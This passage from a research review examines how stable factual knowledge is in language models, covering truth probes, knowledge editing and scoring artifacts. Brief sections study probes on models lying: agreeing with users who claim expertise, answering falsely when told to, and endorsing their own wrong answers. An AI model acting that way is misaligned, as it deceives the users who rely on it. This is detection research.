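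LSS can miss movement that all the facts share. Jang and colleagues raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1% by adding the same direction to the hidden state for every fact. If all the facts move together in that direction, the correction in step 2 removes the movement, so LSS can be high even though the model fails on every question. In the translation experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, a shift and rotation shared by all claims closed most of the gap between English and other languages, which also suggests that shared movement matters.

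Jang and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and taught them the facts artificially. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 60.3% right with the list-style prompt before any replacement, so failures as complete as Pythia's may be rare in models with broader training.

### Places, companies and other kinds of fact

Shi and colleagues do not publish a stability score for each of their 21 types of fact, so their results can't show whether, for example, facts about places are more stable than facts about companies. Ranking the types by stability would also be uncertain because the benchmark has only about 123 facts per type on average. In their tests, KTS was reliable in 86% of cases when a type had 100 facts and in all cases when it had 200.

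The closest comparison is *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, in which Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) study which parts of a model a fact depends on, rather than how far the hidden state moves. They asked for each fact in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-false statements. For each pairing of fact and format, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens) that the model needed only for that pairing.

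They found such sets in every model they tried. For the official languages of countries in OLMo 2 7B, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. The same fact therefore seems to depend on largely different parts of the model in different formats.

The next table averages the results for three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Overlap is the share of neurons that appear in both sets when the same fact is put in two formats. Entanglement is 0 when switching off a set of neurons destroys its own answer and affects nothing else.

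| Kind of fact | Overlap | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Capital of a country | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Official language of a country | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| City of a company's headquarters | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Instrument a musician plays | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Facts about companies and facts about places hardly differ in this respect. But Elhelo and colleagues included only facts that the model recalled reliably in every format. If facts about companies fail more often when the format changes, this filter would have removed the evidence.

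The format makes a larger difference than the kind of fact. Averaged over all five kinds, entanglement was 0.25 for true-false statements and 0.12 for open questions, so the parts needed for a true-false verdict were harder to separate from the rest. The researchers also followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B. In 48% of the cases they could test, the model already knew a fact in one format and could handle a second format in general, but failed on that fact in the second format.

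The facts that Jang and colleagues taught their models don't have this selection problem. They taught Pythia-410M five kinds of fact together, then tested the copy that had seen only statements. With the unfamiliar list-style prompt, its accuracy was low for facts about both places and organisations: 0.2% for capitals, 0.4% for currencies, 3.8% for populations and 0.1% for founders of organisations. It was 34.4% for birth years, and they suggest that years follow a colon more readily than other answers do. The copy trained on five forms scored between 97% and 99% on all five kinds.

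Answers differ more between languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) measures this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when a model gives the same answers equally often in two languages and grows as the answers diverge. The divergence averaged 0.13 for capitals, 0.36 for religions, 0.40 for cities of origin and 0.41 for occupations. Some of this divergence may not involve errors, because a person's occupation can be described correctly in several ways, while a country usually has one capital.

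Some of this inconsistency may also reflect facts that a model never learned in one of the languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that consistency with English depends mainly on whether the model recalls the fact in the other language. In Arabic, accuracy on places of birth was close to zero. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) similarly found that capitals, continents and official languages were the easiest facts to recall in English and Persian, while accuracy on places of death was near chance. Biographical facts therefore look unstable partly because models haven't learned them well.

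### Training for stability

Shi and colleagues also applied their measures to knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact in a trained model. An edit might make a model answer that Surat is in Pakistan. Edits often work for the original wording but fail when someone rephrases the question.

For each edit, the LatentDPO method uses either the ordinary version or one that also adds a correction to the last token's hidden state whenever a prompt resembles the edited fact. A simple classifier with 14 inputs chooses between them. In its training, 70% of the reward depends on whether the edit succeeds and 30% on stability.

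The table shows results for 1,998 edits to Llama 2 7B with three existing editing methods. Generality is the success rate on two paraphrases, and specificity is the share of related facts that the edit correctly left unchanged.

| Editing method | Success in original wording | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9% → 99.9% | 67.4% → 75.8% | 93.9% → 93.3% |
| MEMIT | 76.1% → 90.8% | 54.2% → 69.2% | 74.4% → 73.5% |
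| SAKE | 96.7% → 97.7% | 80.7% → 88.4% | 84.7% → 83.7% |

Generality rose by 8 to 15 points, while specificity fell by at most 1 point. The gains for GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, were similar. However, Shi and colleagues compare LatentDPO only with the ordinary edits. Applying the correction to every edit might have worked just as well, which would mean that the stability measures didn't help.

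LatentDPO also doesn't train a model to have more stable hidden states; its classifier only determines when to apply an existing correction. The classifier's stability inputs are simplified versions of LSS and KTS. These versions compare random groups of prompts in the final layer instead of different formats and languages.

While training Pythia-410M on ordinary statements of new capitals, Jang and colleagues shifted the hidden state before each answer toward the one that a differently worded prompt would produce. They then tested the model without any shift, on a prompt ("The capital of X:") that they had not used to calculate the shifts. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after random shifts. Rewriting 5% of the new facts in other forms raised accuracy less, to 72%. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, random shifts raised accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2%, and targeted shifts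 raised it to 99.3%.

A simpler approach is to train on varied wording, as Yu and colleagues did with paraphrases written by their model Hallucination-R1. They first trained it to write varied paraphrases that kept the question's meaning, then rewarded it only for those that also made a small question-answering model answer incorrectly.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on Hallucination-R1's paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions, a collection of short factual questions, pairing each paraphrase with the correct answer. To test the fine-tuned model, they had several models write up to eight paraphrases of each test question. These are the results for paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3, whose style was not in the fine-tuning data.

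| Measure | PopQA | SimpleQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to individual paraphrases | 15.9% → 17.9% | 21.6% → 26.3% |
| Questions with every paraphrase answered correctly | 6.1% → 10.6% | 5.7% → 18.3% |
| Questions with at least one paraphrase answered correctly | 26.5% → 24.5% | 42.0% → 36.0% |

After fine-tuning, the model was more consistent but had not learned more facts. Among the PopQA questions it got right at least once, the share for which it answered every paraphrase correctly rose from 23% to 43%. On SimpleQuestions, the share rose from 14% to 51%, although the model may also have learned what kinds of answers are typical of that dataset. PopQA is the better test because the training questions did not come from it.

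Yu and colleagues didn't compare fine-tuning on difficult paraphrases with fine-tuning on the original questions or on ordinary paraphrases, so it isn't clear that the difficult ones were necessary. They also measured only the fine-tuned model's answers. Its hidden states may have become more stable, or it may have learned to give the same answer even though its hidden states vary as much between phrasings as before.

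## Whether falling accuracy reveals brittle knowledge

Haller and colleagues argue that falling separability is evidence of brittle knowledge. A model with robust knowledge should be able to tell a true statement from a false one however it is spelled or worded. But new probes trained and tested on perturbed statements separate true from false less well than probes trained and tested on the originals. They conclude that the model's hidden states carry less information about truth when the wording is unfamiliar. They don't rule out other causes of unstable benchmark scores, but think brittle knowledge probably plays a large part.

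This argument assumes that the perturbed text still states the fact, that a probe would find the information if it were there, and that one probe works for every kind of fact in a dataset. There are reasons to doubt each assumption. Another objection is that apparent errors come from bad scoring, but this applies mainly to experiments on models' written answers.

### Misreading or forgetting

Because the typos fall at random positions, some of them damage names. "The city of Surat is located in India." has 38 characters, 10 of them in the two names. A typo on a random character therefore has a 26% chance of hitting a name. With five such typos, the chance that at least one hits a name is 1 − (28/38)⁵, or 78%.

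Altering a name can make it unreadable or turn it into a different name. Changing one letter turns Surat into Murat, a town in France, or Iran into Iraq. If "The city of Surat is located in India" becomes "The city of Murat is located in India", the statement is now false but would keep the label "true", so a model that correctly rejected it would be marked wrong.

Some kinds of scrambling remove more information from text than others. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) compares versions of BERT trained on clean text, on words with their inner letters reordered, and on words with all their letters reordered. Reordering the inner letters preserved most of the information, and more training could improve the results. Reordering all the letters destroyed some of the information.

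The rest of the sentence may not help a model much in understanding a scrambled word. *Word Form Matters* (2025) tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters and found that they recovered the word's meaning mainly from its form, and that removing the surrounding words made little difference.

How far unreadable names lower AUC depends on how the probe scores them. Suppose that a share u of the statements is unreadable and that the probe classifies all the others perfectly. If it gives the unreadable ones middling scores, it has to guess only when both statements in a pair are unreadable, so

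AUC = 1 − u²/2

If it confidently calls them true or false at random, then

AUC = 1 − u/2

If half of the statements are unreadable, AUC is 0.875 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Misreading can therefore explain a moderate fall, but AUC would fall to near chance only if most of the statements were unreadable or mislabelled. Misreading can't explain why AUC fell with "Yoda" word order, which leaves every word intact.

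One control would be to put the same number of typos in only the names or only the other words. A better one would be to ask the model which city the misspelled name refers to and calculate AUC only for statements where it answers correctly. If AUC is as high for the misspelled versions of these statements as for the originals, the model still separates true from false when it can read the text. If AUC still falls, misreading isn't the cause.

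The experimenter should hide the country when asking about the city. Otherwise the model could use "India" to guess "Surat" and would identify more cities in true statements than in false ones. Haller and colleagues report neither control.

### Looking in the wrong layer or at the wrong token

Haller and colleagues probed the same layer and the last token for every perturbation. If a model needs more layers to interpret garbled text, the new probes may have used too early a layer.

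The best layer for probing varies with the task. Poulis and colleagues' probes on Llama 3.1 8B handled simple city statements from layer 4 onwards, but on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", AUC was still only about 0.65 at layer 12 and peaked much later. Adding a question about whether the statement was correct also made some probes succeed only at later layers, even though the statement itself had not changed.

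The choice of token is open to a similar objection. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that "The city of Riga is in Latvia." makes its claim at the word "Latvia", and that the model need not carry its verdict forward to the full stop. Their probe, sAwMIL, which P-StaT also uses, therefore examines every token. They train it in three stages:

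1. They train a classifier on whole statements, assuming only that at least one token in each true statement carries a sign of truth.
2. They use this classifier to score every token. The highest-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim ("Latvia") become positive examples, and all other tokens become negative ones.
3. They train the final classifier on these individual tokens.

sAwMIL was tested on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A simpler classifier that used only the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on the kind of statement it was trained on. The last token therefore seems a reasonable place to look in clean text. It may be a worse one in perturbed text, where a typo can delete the full stop and Yoda word order ends the sentence with "is" instead of "India".

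P(True) avoids both problems because it uses the model's final output. On the True-False dataset, P(True) fell more steeply than either probe in Llama 3.1 8B, so a badly placed probe can't be the whole explanation for that model. It remains a serious possibility for the 70B version.

Retraining also makes a lower AUC harder to interpret, because either the changed text or the changed probe could have caused it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) compared retrained and unchanged probes on 14 versions of an instruction to Llama 3.1 8B. Jayabahu trained the probes on cases where the model was supposed to answer truthfully and tested them on cases where it was supposed to answer falsely.

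Retrained probes had AUCs from 0.08 to 1.00, while a single unchanged probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.00. For one version, both probes were perfect on new cases of the kind they had learned from, but on the other kind the retrained probe scored 0.08 and the unchanged probe scored 0.986. The hidden states still contained the information, although the retrained probe ranked the cases the wrong way round.

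Haller and colleagues train and test on the same kind of text, so their probes are less exposed to this problem. Unchanged probes aren't always better. On a harder task, Jayabahu's unchanged probes fell as low as 0.28, while retrained ones reached 1.00. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both.

A stricter version of the experiment by Haller and colleagues would search all layers and tokens again for each perturbation, using a separate set of statements to choose the layer and token. It would also vary the amount of the probe's training data. Noise makes hidden states more varied, so the roughly 5,000 statements that are enough for a probe on clean True-False text may be too few for garbled text.

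### Different kinds of truth

A probe trained on a mixed dataset has to use one boundary for every kind of fact. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction for cities and another for chemical elements. A perturbation could push these directions further apart while leaving true and false statements about cities as easy to separate as before. The AUC of a probe trained on both categories would still fall.

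*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests how far such directions differ. The researchers used five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They took 4,000 ethical statements from an existing dataset and had Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 statements for each of the other kinds. They also included two kinds of lying. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the model is told to play a dishonest person and then given true and false statements from the True-False dataset.

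In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. Probes trained on the kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying.

The researchers could predict these results almost perfectly from the angle between two probes' directions, but only after adjusting for how much the hidden states vary. For two probes with weights a and b, and hidden states with covariance Σ, their measure of similarity is

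aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

The probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose, though, that the first number in the hidden states has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The adjusted similarity is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83, because both probes depend mostly on the first number. Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

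To look for shared directions, the researchers trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated the process. The first direction had an accuracy of at least 85% in every domain. After they removed the shared directions, probes trained on a single domain still worked in that domain but were close to chance in the others. The hidden states therefore contain both general and domain-specific directions, and a probe trained on one domain can learn a mixture of the two that fails in another.

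Poulis and colleagues kept the domain the same and made the task harder. The examples below follow the form of their six city tasks.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | Surat is in India. |
| Negation | Surat is not in Norway. |
| Two facts | Surat is in India and Oslo is in Norway. |
| Counting in a list of two | Exactly 2 of these cities are in India: Surat, Mumbai. |
| Counting in a list of five | Exactly 2 of these cities are in India: Surat, Oslo, Lima, Mumbai, Paris. |
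| Counting for two countries | Exactly 2 of these cities are in India and 1 is in Peru: Surat, Oslo, Lima, Mumbai, Paris, Athens. |

Probes trained on each of the first four tasks were almost perfect on that task. For lists of five, a probe trained on such lists scored 0.82, and one trained on lists of two scored 0.57. Most of the drop appeared once the list had three cities. The model can judge a list of two by checking whether both cities are in the country, but a longer list requires it to count.

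All six tasks depend on the same knowledge of where cities are, so the lower AUC doesn't show that the model has lost any of it. Noisy text may lower AUC in a similar way if the model must repair words before it can judge the claim. The comparison is imperfect because the harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the model itself could answer the counting questions.

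Whether a failure to repair text counts as brittle knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. Haller and colleagues require robust knowledge to survive superficial changes, so the failure counts under their definition. Someone who defines knowledge as what the model has stored would say the knowledge is intact but the model can't apply it to this input.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad question whether "true" and "false" are enough classes for a probe. They gave their probe, sAwMIL, a third class, "neither", for statements about invented places, medicines and words. Probes with only the first two classes often confidently labelled such statements true or false, even when they could abstain.

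They also trained separate classifiers to recognise true statements and false statements. For sAwMIL, the two classifiers' directions had an average effective rank of 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. If falsehood were simply the opposite of truth, the directions would lie on one line and the rank would be 1.

A typo can make a real city look like an invented one, so a three-class probe such as sAwMIL could help to diagnose the fall in AUC. If the model no longer recognises "Surat", its hidden state should resemble those for invented cities, and the probe should label the statement "neither". If the probe confuses true statements with false ones, an unrecognised name is a less likely explanation. No published experiment seems to have applied sAwMIL to misspelled statements.

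A probe's failure to transfer between domains is not a sign of brittleness. A transfer test trains a probe on one domain, such as cities, and applies it to another, such as medicines, with all statements in clean text. It measures whether the probe's boundary suits both domains. A brittleness test keeps the facts the same, changes their wording and trains a new probe on the reworded statements.

A model could pass either test and fail the other. If it used unrelated but stable directions for cities and medicines, the city probe would be at chance on medicines, but new probes for each domain would keep their AUC on misspelled text. If it used one direction for both domains and typos blurred that direction, the city probe would transfer perfectly to medicines on clean text, but AUC would fall in both domains on misspelled text.

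Typos probably don't lower AUC on the True-False dataset mainly by pushing apart the directions for different kinds of fact. If they did, a non-linear probe should lose less AUC than a linear one, because it can use different boundaries for different kinds of fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell with nearly the same slope for both probes. Training a new probe for each category on perturbed text would test this more directly.

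### Errors that come from scoring

Some apparent brittleness in models' answers disappears when the scoring improves. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each question. The templates varied the instructions and the option labels, such as letters or numbers, but not the question itself.

The researchers compared two ways of scoring the results. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. In the alternative, the model writes an answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash judges whether it matches the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B under the usual method ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

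Model rankings also became more consistent. The next table gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template. The figures for the three multiple-choice benchmarks cover four open-weight models, and those for MATH cover all seven.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
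| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Scores on MATH hardly changed because its usual scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the comparison changes the answer format as well as the scoring, since the model writes an answer instead of only assigning probabilities to the options. Part of the improvement may come from the freer format.

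Some real variation remains. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of those from the difficult science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Across all six benchmarks the figure was 73%, so correctness depended on the template for about a quarter of the questions.

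This objection doesn't affect Haller and colleagues' probe results. The experimenter supplies each statement and its label, and the probe's score comes from the hidden state, so there is no written answer for a program to misread. P(True) is more vulnerable to the objection because it compares the probabilities of two option letters, but Haller and colleagues change only the statement and keep the question about it the same.

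Scoring can matter for other probes. Servedio and colleagues, for example, used TriviaQA to train a probe to predict whether a model's own answers were right, which required marking those answers first. If the marking is less reliable for reworded questions, the probe's AUC can fall even though the hidden states are as informative as before.

### Information that the model may not use

Even a perfect AUC shows only that a probe can predict the labels. The probe may be tracking what the model accepts as true rather than what is true, and the two usually coincide. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated them by asking four models with up to 14 billion parameters to judge their own answers to questions about mathematics and films. The two differ when, for example, a model answers 197 to 14 × 14 and then confidently judges that answer correct.

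Lu trained probes on right and wrong answers from one subject and tested them on the other, using only cases where the model's judgment was confidently mistaken. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. These cases are a selected minority, but they affect how to interpret a fall in AUC. If probes mostly track the model's judgment, P(True) and a probe partly measure the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

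A direction that predicts truth may also have little influence on the model's output. Researchers test this by steering: they add the direction to the hidden state and check whether the output changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why the best direction for prediction can differ from the best one for steering.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. Truth adds 1 to the first, and unrelated noise adds the same random amount to both. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are 1 and −1. But truth affects only the first number, so an experimenter should raise only that number to make a false statement's hidden state resemble a true one's. Moving along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which might disturb something else.

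*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that, for various concepts, unrestricted probes relied partly on directions that predicted the concept but hardly affected what the model wrote. Restricting the probes to directions with a strong effect on the output lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but made steering much more effective.

Experiments on truth gave similar results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio about 5% higher. Steering along the general direction, which predicted truth in every domain, lowered the log ratio by 0.07, possibly because that direction also reflects agreement with users,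 which has little to do with factual questions.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared how much steering along a probe's direction changed the probability of a correct ending with how much it changed that of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL and 0.41 for the probe designed by Bürger and colleagues, although the latter was much worse at classifying statements. How well a probe classifies statements is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction affects the model's output.

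A new probe could keep an AUC of 0.95 on misspelled statements while the model's answers became wrong, because the model might not use the direction the probe found. AUC could also drop to 0.7 while the answers stayed right, if the model used information the probe missed. An experimenter could test whether the new probe's direction affects the answers by steering the model along it while the model judges misspelled statements. Haller and colleagues measured separability but did not intervene in this way.
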